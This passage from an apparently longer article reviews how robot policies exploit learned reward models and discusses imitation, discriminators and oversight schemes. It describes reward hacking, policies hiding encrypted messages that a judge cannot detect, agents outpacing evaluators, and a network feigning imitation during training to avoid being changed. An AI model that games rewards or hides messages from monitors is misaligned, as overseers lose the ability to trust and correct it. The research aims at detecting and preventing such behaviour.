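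Real scores vary within each group, and under strong optimisation the highest ones matter most. If wrong-object failures score highest, they eventually displace successes too. This happened in a restricted version of the drawer experiment, where training could only choose among 24 fixed sequences of the random noise that the policy turns into actions. In one run, wrong-object failures rose from 8 to 54 out of 64 attempts, and successes fell from 12 to 4. Anyone watching the success rate would have noticed the problem in that run, but not in the earlier ones.

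Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, had derived the same condition for language models that endorse a user's false beliefs. They also show that the change in a behaviour's frequency is proportional to $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is its starting frequency. This change is therefore zero for behaviour that the starting policy never produces, and can be largest for behaviour it produces half the time.

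### Competing with a success

On the drawer task, a wrong-object failure can replace any other attempt. In the stacking task, the arm has to put a bright red cube on a wooden block and leave a decoy cube alone. The starting policy chose largely by position, so swapping the cubes mostly swapped which one it stacked. A wrong stack therefore replaces a correct one, and the relevant comparison is with the mean reward of correct stacks.

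Robometer gave stacks higher scores when the cube came from the second of the two positions, whichever cube was there. With a near-red decoy in that position, wrong stacks averaged .67 and correct ones .55, so the team predicted that wrong stacks would become more common. They rose from 20% to 69% of attempts. With the cubes swapped, wrong stacks averaged .52 and correct ones .73. The team predicted no increase, and wrong stacks fell from 18% to zero.

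In the third placement, the decoy was again in the favoured position but was blue in half of the training attempts. Robometer gave stacked blue cubes a score of only .17. The policy chose one position for both colours, and the correct cube's position scored higher on average across the two colours. Wrong stacks again fell from 18% to zero, as predicted.

The rule's prediction depends on the comparison group. In the swapped placement, all attempts together averaged .34, so comparing wrong stacks with that average would have incorrectly predicted growth. Applying the rule requires knowing what the policy would otherwise have done, and one way to find out is to swap the objects and run the policy again.

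### A check that needs no training

*CriticHack* turns the rule into a four-step check:

1. Run the starting policy once from each of the evaluation's starting conditions.
2. Label every attempt as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure.
3. Score every attempt with the candidate reward.
4. Compare the mean score of the wrong-object failures with the mean score of the attempts they compete with. If it is higher, expect training to make them more common.

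The check took between 120 and 512 attempts in the team's studies, compared with 5,040 for a single training run. A simulator can supply the labels, and on a real robot a person can label a few hundred videos by hand. In videos of the starting policy running on the real arm, wrong-object failures averaged .59, compared with .10 for all attempts, so the check gives the right warning on real images too.

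The table shows all nine studies. The re-rendered reward is a repair described below.

| Task and reward | Mean, wrong-object | Mean, competing attempts | Predicted growth | Wrong-object rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drawer, Robometer | .61 | .32 | Yes | 14% → 25% |
| Drawer, RoboReward | .95 | .79 | Yes | 14% → 26% |
| Drawer, Robometer's recipe | .70 | .63 | Yes | 14% → 25% |
| Drawer, Robometer, second starting policy | .70 | .34 | Yes | 17% → 20% |
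| Drawer, re-rendered Robometer | .19 | .27 | No | 14% → 16% |
| Stacking, near-red decoy in the favoured position | .67 | .55 | Yes | 20% → 69% |
| Stacking, target in the favoured position | .52 | .73 | No | 18% → 0% |
| Stacking, decoy of either colour in the favoured position | .45 | .67 | No | 18% → 0% |
| Stacking, re-rendered Robometer | .01 | .55 | No | 20% → 0% |

The prediction held in all nine studies, if growth means an increase beyond what training on the true reward produced. The team made seven of the nine predictions before training. This is a good record, but the studies cover only two tasks and three starting policies, so they aren't nine independent tests.

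The rule also predicts the direction of a change better than its size. For the drawer results, the full formula predicted that wrong-object failures would rise by 7.2 points under Robometer, but they rose by 10.2. For a reward based on a task-specific success classifier, it predicted a 33-point gain in success, but the measured gain was 16.

### Changing the reward

If the check predicts that wrong-object failures will increase, training more gently only delays the increase. From the second starting policy, these failures were above their starting level at every checkpoint, by 0.7 points after a quarter of training and 3.8 by the end. Subtracting the score for "open the top drawer" from the score for "open the middle drawer" also didn't help. It made the ranking worse, because successes scored higher than wrong-object failures under both instructions, so the subtraction lowered the successes'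 scores more.

The repair that worked removes the credit for moving objects that the instruction doesn't name. After each simulated attempt, the software restores the saved state for each of the eight frames, puts those objects back in their original places, and redraws the image. The robot and the named object stay as they were in that frame. Robometer then scores the edited images with the same instruction. If the arm pulled out the upper drawer when the instruction didn't name it, the edited images show the arm in mid-air and the drawer unmoved, so the score is low.

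On the stacking placement where the rate of wrong stacks had risen to 69%, training on the re-rendered reward eliminated wrong stacks and raised success from 19% to 82%. On the drawer task, it raised success by 14.1 points and left wrong-object failures roughly unchanged, much like training on true completion. On the real arm, the resulting policies opened the wrong drawer in 10.8% of trials, compared with 24.2% for ordinary Robometer training, and succeeded about as often.

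Two control experiments help explain the result. Rendering the images again without moving anything back did not help, so the second rendering alone does not account for the improvement. Setting the reward to zero whenever another object moved by more than 1 mm was much worse than doing nothing. Of the starting policy's 88 successes, 85 had nudged another drawer by at least that much, and training with this rule cut successes to 25.

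Re-rendering requires no outcome labels, but it requires a simulator that can restore its state and a list of the objects each instruction names. Policies trained this way can be transferred to a real robot, as they were here, but re-rendered images are not available for scoring a robot that practises in a real kitchen. The method also leaves some errors in the edited images. If the robot puts the right bowl on the wrong shelf, the bowl stays there because the instruction names it.

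If labelled attempts are available, a task-specific classifier can provide the reward. The team trained a small success classifier on 384 labelled drawer attempts, many of them from policies that had already trained on learned rewards. It gave the second starting policy's wrong-object failures an average score of .05, below the overall average of .12. Training on its score raised success by 15.8 points without increasing wrong-object failures. Multiplying its score by Robometer's gave practically the same result, so the general-purpose model added nothing measurable to the task-specific classifier.

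### Failures that nobody named

The pre-training check covers only the failure types that someone has labeled. If the team had grouped all failures together, the check would have shown successes scoring above failures and flagged no problem. *CriticHack* tested only wrong-object failures, on two simulated tasks and one real cabinet, although the derivation applies to any type of outcome.

Putting an object in the wrong place is an obvious type of error to add. In the benchmark by Liang and colleagues, general-purpose vision-language models often lowered their progress scores after the robot dropped something, but after it misplaced an object they did so barely more often than at any other time. Specialised reward models did better, but each missed at least half of the misplacements. On camera, an object set down neatly in the wrong place looks like progress, unlike a dropped one.

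Tests before training can also miss rare failures. If a failure occurs once in 500 attempts, there is about a 36% chance that a batch of 512 contains none. The arm pose that fooled the fixed classifier in the pushing task might never have appeared before training. The formula also can't predict new behaviour that training creates, because it only reweights old behaviour. The measurements therefore have to continue during training.

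### Measurements during training

The most useful of these is still an outcome measured without the reward model, such as the simulator's record of an object's position. *SOLE-R1* (Schroeder, Weng and colleagues, 2026) presents a reward model that reasons in words about a video, and plots the model's estimate of success against true success for each task. A high estimate with low true success means the policy is exploiting the reward. If both are low, the reward is probably too flat or noisy to learn from. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro mostly failed in the first way, while SOLE-R1 more often failed in the second.

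That plot would not have shown the wrong-drawer problem, because Robometer's average score and true success rose together. Detecting such a problem also requires counting each type of failure separately.

Using another AI model to count successes is convenient but risky. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested 13 models on 2,197 robot attempts from 14 sources. The best, Gemini 3 Flash, reached a balanced accuracy of .77, where guessing gives .50. No model exceeded .60 on assembly tasks that depend on whether parts made contact. When the evidence was ambiguous, the models tended to call the attempt a success, which is the harmful direction of error for a reward. Cropping the video to the region that decided the outcome improved the best model's score by about two points.

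Newer models are better at comparing whole attempts. In the benchmark by Liang and colleagues, GPT-6.1 Sol picked the most complete attempt at a task at least three quarters of the time, compared with less than half for random choice. But no evaluator could report that the camera view was insufficient, and most of those asked to compare two frames still reported progress when the view showed nothing of the task. Liang and colleagues conclude that today's reward models can reasonably be used to select and filter recordings, and that full policy training should come last because it optimizes the score most strongly.

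Human reviewers should start with the highest-scoring attempts, for the same reason that the cloth-draping robot asked about its highest-scoring images. In the study that began from the second starting policy, 13 of the 16 attempts that Robometer scored highest were wrong-object failures, although such failures made up only 17% of the 20,992 attempts. Watching 16 short videos takes a few minutes and can reveal a failure type that nobody had listed.

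Reviewers should note how the robot did the task as well as whether it finished. *Position* (Tian, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) compared three reward models with human judgements of real robot videos. The models' rankings of two attempts matched people's 72% to 77% of the time for picking and placing objects, but only 52% to 62% for using tools. In one video, the robot knocked a lid into a bowl it had been told to avoid, and all three models' scores kept rising.

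### Checking successes with other sensors

A faked grasp can fool reviewers who watch only the reward model's camera. In *How Visible Are Silent Manipulation Failures?*, Bedi (2026) asked which sensors can reveal that a robot's reported success was false. Bedi simulated two tasks for a two-armed robot, passing a cube from one arm to the other and inserting a peg, and kept 500 attempts at each that a simple check of the robot's own motion had reported as successes. Of these, 48% of the cube attempts and 32% of the peg attempts had actually failed.

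Bedi then trained one detector on joint speeds and another on the object's position and size in the final camera image. The table shows the share of false successes each detector caught.

| Task | Joint speeds | Camera |
|---|---|---|
| Passing a cube | 97% | 99% |
| Inserting a peg | 65% | 94% |

The joint-speed figures are probably too high for a real robot. The simulation had no sensor noise, and the two groups' average speeds differed by as little as 0.1%, which real noise would hide. The scripted controller also adjusted its path to the peg's true position, so its motion contained clues that another policy's might not. The study used only one random seed. It supports adding a camera that shows the object clearly, but gives little reason to trust joint data alone for insertion.

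A single force reading can mislead during insertion. *CoTacWAM* (2026), a robot system that combines vision and touch, notes that a part meets strong resistance both when it seats correctly and when it jams against the edge of the socket. Its failure detector therefore uses the recent history of force and motion, and raises an alarm only when the evidence persists. *ProTracer* (2026) combines video with records of the gripper's state and position to find when a failed attempt first went wrong, which helps decide which near misses to add to the training set.

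### A checklist

1. Write down what counts as success and list the plausible failures before looking at any scores. Include the requested action on every other object in the scene, and the right object in the wrong place.
2. Choose a way to measure outcomes that doesn't use the reward model or depend only on its camera.
3. Run the starting policy a few hundred times and label every attempt by type.
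4. Calculate the AUROC separately for each type of failure.
5. Rescore the same videos with an instruction that names a different object, and check that the ranking reverses. Then reword the original instruction and check that the scores stay put. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) is a benchmark for this second problem.
6. Compare each failure type's mean score with that of the attempts it competes with. If you aren't sure which those are, swap the objects and run the policy again.
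7. If any type scores above its competitors, change the reward and repeat steps 4 to 6 on the same recordings.
8. Watch the highest-scoring attempts. Add any new kind of failure to the list and relabel.
9. Start with a short training run. At each checkpoint, plot the reward, true success and the rate of every failure type.
10. Stop if a failure type keeps growing, even if success is growing too. Label a new batch of attempts from the current policy and return to step 4.
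11. Before deployment, test the final policy on the real robot with a second sensor or camera, and compare it with the starting policy in alternating trials.

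## Whether matching examples captures what people want

Tests can uncover particular mistakes in a learned reward, but they can't establish whether examples are able to specify a goal in the first place. The case that they can is a short argument:

1. People can supply examples of things they can't define.
2. A good enough discriminator detects any difference between the examples and the policy's behaviour that matters.
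3. A policy that the discriminator can't tell from the examples is therefore as good as the examples.

The first claim is hard to dispute for goals like a draped cloth or a natural walk, but the other two hold only under conditions that are easy to overlook.

### Differences that a judge cannot detect

Jessica Taylor's Arbital note *Safe training procedures for human-imitators* considers a system that learns to answer questions as a person would, while a discriminator tries to tell its answers from human ones. If people always solve the Sudoku puzzles they receive and the system can't, the discriminator can identify the system's answers every time, because checking a completed grid is much easier than completing one. The system's developers then at least find out that it is failing.

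Suppose people submit photographs of cat drawings, and the system submits equally good photographs with messages hidden in them. If the discriminator can't find the messages, both kinds of photograph get the same score, and training does nothing to remove the messages.

A more intelligent judge may not help. Taylor and colleagues (2016) describe a system that hides an encrypted message in the lowest-order bits of a picture, which would otherwise be random. The system can encrypt the message with the recipient's public key, but a judge without the private key has no effective way to distinguish it from random bits, even if the judge is more intelligent than the system. They also describe a program that produces a novel by rewording an existing one. A reader could notice this by comparing the two books, but would first have to find the original.

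Whether a discriminator is good enough therefore depends on the policy, because the discriminator must be able to detect any way the policy's output can differ from the examples. In another of their examples, a judge that can assess grammar but not content trains a system to write grammatical answers whether or not they are correct. The same judge would be adequate for a policy that made only grammatical mistakes. An adequate discriminator can become inadequate when the policy learns something new.

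Making the discriminator much larger than the policy doesn't guarantee that a policy that fools it matches the target distribution. Chen, Li and colleagues (2022) prove this under a standard cryptographic assumption in *Minimax Optimality (Probably) Doesn't Imply Distribution Learning for GANs*. They construct simple generators whose output is far from the target in Wasserstein distance, but which no discriminator network of feasible size and steepness can tell apart from the target. They also built a generator of this kind, and a discriminator trained by standard methods failed to distinguish its output from the target. The proof doesn't show that ordinary training would find such a generator, and the undetected difference may not be one that anybody cares about.

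Taylor's note compares the discriminator with retrodiction, in which the system assigns a probability to each possible answer. Its score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the person's actual answer. This removes the incentive problem with hidden messages, because a model that reserved half its probability for pictures carrying its own message would lose $\log 2$, about 0.69, from its score on nearly every human picture, whether or not anyone could detect the message.

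Retrodiction has drawbacks too. Some behaviour may be easy to produce but hard to describe as a distribution that provably gives the human's answer a high probability. The score also doesn't show when the system is doing badly in absolute terms, whereas a discriminator that checks Sudoku grids does.

### When the policy cannot match the examples

A discriminator can also detect differences that don't matter. In Arbital's *Against mimicry*, Paul Christiano imagines a person teaching a robot to stack blocks. The person succeeds 95% of the time, in about three seconds, and the other 5% of the time knocks the blocks over. The robot can stack the blocks too, but it needs ten seconds, and it can knock them over almost exactly as the person does.

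By most measures of resemblance, the robot imitates the person best by knocking the pile over every time. If it always stacks slowly, its behaviour never overlaps with the person's, and the Jensen–Shannon divergence between them is at its maximum. If it always fails, the divergence is about 14% lower, and every increase in the failure rate reduces it. But the person wants a slow, successful stack, which appears in none of the examples.

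The argument for matching doesn't cover such a case, because it applies only to policies that the discriminator can't tell from the examples. A robot that can't match the examples is still rewarded for getting closer to them, and the nearest behaviour it can reach may be useless. Christiano concludes that the sensible response is to fall back on maximising some judgement of quality, because despite the problems of maximisation, it is the only response that researchers really understand.

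### Meeting halfway

Arbital's *Mimicry and meeting halfway*, also by Christiano, tries to make imitation work by having the person change as well. Hugh is the human overseer, Arthur is the AI system in training, and Eva is the AI discriminator. In each round, Hugh and Arthur both attempt the task, and Eva classifies each output as Hugh's or Arthur's. Arthur earns reward when Eva attributes his output to Hugh. Hugh tries to make Eva mistake him for Arthur while still completing the task.

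In the blocks example, Eva would first learn that fast stacks come from Hugh. Hugh would respond by taking ten seconds, and would stop knocking the pile over because he has to succeed. Eva would then associate slow, successful stacking with Hugh, so Arthur could earn a good score by stacking the blocks.

Christiano describes what this procedure can teach as the "intersection" of Hugh's and Arthur's abilities. The intersection can do a task if each of them can do it in a way that Eva can't distinguish from the other's. More formally, Eva must be unable to learn a division of the successful methods into two sets, $H$ and $A$, such that

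- Hugh can't learn to succeed by any method in $A$, and
- Arthur can't learn to succeed by any method in $H$.

The definition comes from asking when training would get stuck. If Arthur is still failing, Eva can tell Arthur from Hugh, because Hugh always succeeds and Eva can by assumption distinguish success from failure. Eva's classifier also divides the successful methods into those it labels "Hugh" and those it labels "Arthur". Hugh would switch to a method labelled "Arthur" if he could succeed with it, and Arthur's score would improve if it could succeed with a method labelled "Hugh", so training is stuck only if neither can.

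In the blocks example, putting fast stacks in $H$ and slow ones in $A$ doesn't prevent learning, because Hugh can slow down. But if Hugh could move only by walking and Arthur only by crawling, the intersection would contain no way to move.

Christiano likes this game mainly because neither machine optimises for consequences in the world. Eva optimises only for classifying correctly, and Arthur only for Eva's verdict. Hugh does all the planning about how to achieve the task, which makes a carefully engineered catastrophe much less likely. If Eva can recognise catastrophic consequences, Arthur also has a reason to avoid them, because Hugh would be very unlikely to cause them.

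This is more convincing for single outputs than for a robot that acts over many steps. In Christiano's version for everyday use, Arthur's actions usually go ahead unchecked. Occasionally the system pauses before an action takes effect, Hugh prepares his own action without seeing Arthur's, and Eva guesses which is which. In ordinary adversarial imitation learning, by contrast, the policy maximises the sum of its scores over an attempt, so it learns to steer the world towards states that score well later.

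Christiano acknowledges several weaknesses. The intersection may be far weaker than either Hugh or Arthur, and playing the game takes a lot of human labour, so Hugh would join only some of the decisions. He also has to understand Eva's criteria well enough to satisfy them. To reach Arthur's full ability, Hugh would need AI assistants to help him produce better demonstrations, and Christiano is unsure how often this bootstrapping would work. Experience with GANs suggests that Eva and Arthur must also stay roughly equal in ability. Finally, the scheme assumes that Eva can distinguish success from failure, so it doesn't address failures that she can't see.

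### What a perfect match guarantees

Suppose a policy does pass for the expert. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Of Moments and Matching*, give the condition under which it is also as good. Let $J(\pi)$ be a policy's expected total true reward over $T$ steps, $\pi_E$ the expert's policy, and $\mathcal F$ the set of functions that the discriminator can use to compare them. If $\mathcal F$ includes the true reward, then

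$$J(\pi_E)-J(\pi)\;\le\;\sup_{f\in\mathcal F}\left(\mathbb E_{\pi_E}\sum_{t=1}^{T} f(s_t,a_t)-\mathbb E_{\pi}\sum_{t=1}^{T} f(s_t,a_t)\right).$$

The right-hand side is the largest gap under any available function. If it is zero, the policy performs at least as well as the expert, even though nobody has written down the true reward. If the largest gap averages $\varepsilon$ per step, the policy falls short of the expert by at most $\varepsilon T$.

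The guarantee depends on the true reward being in the set, and a discriminator can only use functions of what it observes. Suppose the camera shows only the coaster and the arm, and the policy knocks a glass off the far end of the table on its way to the mug. The person cares about the glass, but no function of the images can account for it, so the true reward isn't in the set and the guarantee doesn't apply. *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* (2022) describes a related obstacle, in which the learner can't directly evaluate the functions it is supposed to match because the expert responds to a context the learner can't see.

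Being as good as the examples also includes being as bad as them. Examples fix a whole distribution, so a perfect match reproduces the person's misses of the coaster too. A designer might try to infer what the person was aiming for and reward that instead. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that behaviour alone can't settle this, however much of it there is. They split a person into a reward, which is what the person wants, and a planner, which turns wants into actions and contains all the person's biases. Very different pairs produce identical behaviour:

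- a perfectly rational planner, with a reward for doing exactly what the person did;
- a planner that ignores the reward and always produces that behaviour, with a reward of zero everywhere;
- a planner that always does the worst thing, with a reward for doing the opposite of what the person did.

Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't rule these explanations out, since they are among the simplest. For any sensible account of the person, there is also another, similarly complex, with the opposite reward. To say that the misses were mistakes, the designer needs an assumption about people that doesn't come from watching them.

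Success photographs supply some of the missing information because a person chose them. By throwing out the pictures of the mug beside the coaster, the person marks those misses as mistakes. Raw recordings contain no such judgement. Even so, the choice reflects only what the person noticed in the pictures.

### The ceiling, and what happens without it

Full demonstrations also limit how good the policy can become. In Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry*, Christiano notes that an early method of this kind can never outperform its expert and reproduces every quirk its classifier can measure. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) expect future agents to become superhuman by learning mostly from their own experience instead.

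The limit is less strict when the examples come from many people. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained a model to predict moves from chess games, and it sometimes played better than every player in its data. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied the effect with simulated experts who wrote about fictional people and places. When each of 100 experts was right about 20% of the facts, a language model trained on their writing answered more than 80% correctly.

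The model did better than a single expert by always giving its most probable answer. The experts' errors were independent, so the correct answer was usually the most common one. When the model instead sampled answers in proportion to their probability, it was about as accurate as a single expert. The improvement therefore came from departing from the examples' distribution. A discriminator would penalise that departure because the experts' usual errors would be missing. Real people also share misconceptions, which a majority vote doesn't remove. Abreu and colleagues show that a model can still do better than each of its sources if people write mostly about what they know.

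Christiano also suggests raising the ceiling on performance by letting the demonstrator use AI tools. In a video game, for example, a person could direct an AI-controlled character with instructions such as "move to point X". These demonstrations might be far better than unaided human play, but the person then has to judge whether the AI's contribution is worth copying.

Defenders of the method can also reply that examples of outcomes don't limit the policy to human performance. A photograph of a mug on a coaster doesn't show how to move the mug there, so the policy can be faster and more reliable than any person and still match every picture. But it can also sweep the other dishes aside to reach the coaster. A discriminator trained on full demonstrations would give that a low score, because no demonstrator moved that way. Without demonstrations, the method loses this protection against exploitation,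 because the final picture alone defines success.

### Letting the judge and the policy improve together

An oversight league is a proposed training scheme in which an agent and an automated evaluator train against each other, so that the evaluator keeps improving. The idea comes from GANs and from leagues of game-playing programs. People supply a fixed set of good behaviours or outcomes, and the agent supplies increasingly subtle bad ones. The starting assumptions are that nobody will write down human values as a formula in time, that a sufficiently capable agent can fool any fixed evaluator, and that people can't improve fast enough to do the evaluating themselves.

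Ordinary co-training already does much of this. The league adds training signals that only the evaluator receives, to keep it slightly ahead of the agent. One idea is to simulate the next few rounds and choose evaluator updates that the agent can't quickly counter. The lead has to be small enough for the agent to keep learning, but the proposal also assumes that losing the lead even briefly would be catastrophic, because the agent could use the opportunity to stay ahead.

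Critics object that this process selects for whatever is easiest to judge. It is easy to measure what makes a person press a "like" button but often hard to measure what the person wants, and pressure from the agent doesn't make the evaluator track the latter. Many different evaluators could agree with the initial examples and reject everything the agent has tried so far, and the scheme doesn't ensure that training ends with the one people intended. Defenders reply that GANs produce images much closer to real ones than their simple training objective might suggest, though they concede that the images still contain artefacts.

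If the examples are rich, the objection holds only in part, because new negatives rule out some wrong evaluators. But a league, like any co-training, can't add a distinction that is missing from the examples.

Keeping the evaluator "ahead" may not be a well-defined aim either. A very weak evaluator could be immune to an agent that fools a far stronger one, if it rejected any agent with that agent's source code. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) also models oversight as a game between unequal players, but it estimates the probability that oversight succeeds given the abilities of both. That probability is a more useful target than a permanent lead, and it allows for the possibility that the evaluator loses.

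### Is imitation at least safer?

Even an imperfect copy of human behaviour might be safer than a system that pursues a goal by any available means. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) argue that an advanced system trained to predict human actions would very probably not cause human extinction. No person has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few people with that control would accept extinction. An advanced system should imitate people well, and one that gained total control and accepted extinction would be an extremely poor imitation of a person.

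Cohen and Hutter answer six counterarguments, most of which involve some part of the imitator taking over its behaviour. One is that "achieve X optimally" is often a simpler idea than "achieve X as a person would", so a learner might learn the first. They reply that a predictor has to fit all its data, and even people's most careful work looks nothing like seizing control of the world to guarantee a result. One could object that a neural network might learn to plan in general before it learns the limits of human planning, and be dangerous in between.

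Another counterargument is that a goal-seeking part of the network might imitate people during training to avoid being changed, then pursue its own aims. Cohen and Hutter answer that the network would also need a part that predicts what a person would do. During training, the goal-seeking part would only approve those predictions. A constant could do that equally well, so further training should gradually remove the goal-seeking part. They concede that this argument isn't conclusive and depends on the network's design.

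Their argument covers prediction, which is closer to Taylor's retrodiction than to training on a discriminator's score. They contrast imitators with reinforcement learners that plan over the long term. Adversarial imitation learning has features of both, because its target is resemblance but it gets there by maximising a learned reward. The safety argument applies to the extent that the system really does resemble what it imitates. Christiano's block-stacking robot shows how a system can optimise for resemblance and still do something its user never would, such as failing every time.

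Adding a separate task reward weakens the case further. Language models are commonly trained on a reward, with a KL penalty that keeps them close to a model that only predicts. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025) show that this penalty can't reliably control an advanced agent if the predictor is a Bayesian model of a trusted person. This is probably because an unsure predictor gives some probability to actions the person would never take. A penalty based on the person's true behaviour would be infinite for such an action, but if the predictor gives it a probability of 1 in 1,000, the penalty is only $\log 1000$, or about 6.9, which a large enough reward outweighs.

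In theory, an imitator that asks for help when it is uncertain avoids this problem. In *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022) prove an upper bound on the probability, under such an imitator, of any event that would have been unlikely with the demonstrator in charge throughout. The bound holds even for events that nobody thought to list, and the imitator needs the demonstrator's help less and less often. So far, however, the method takes too much computation to run without approximations.
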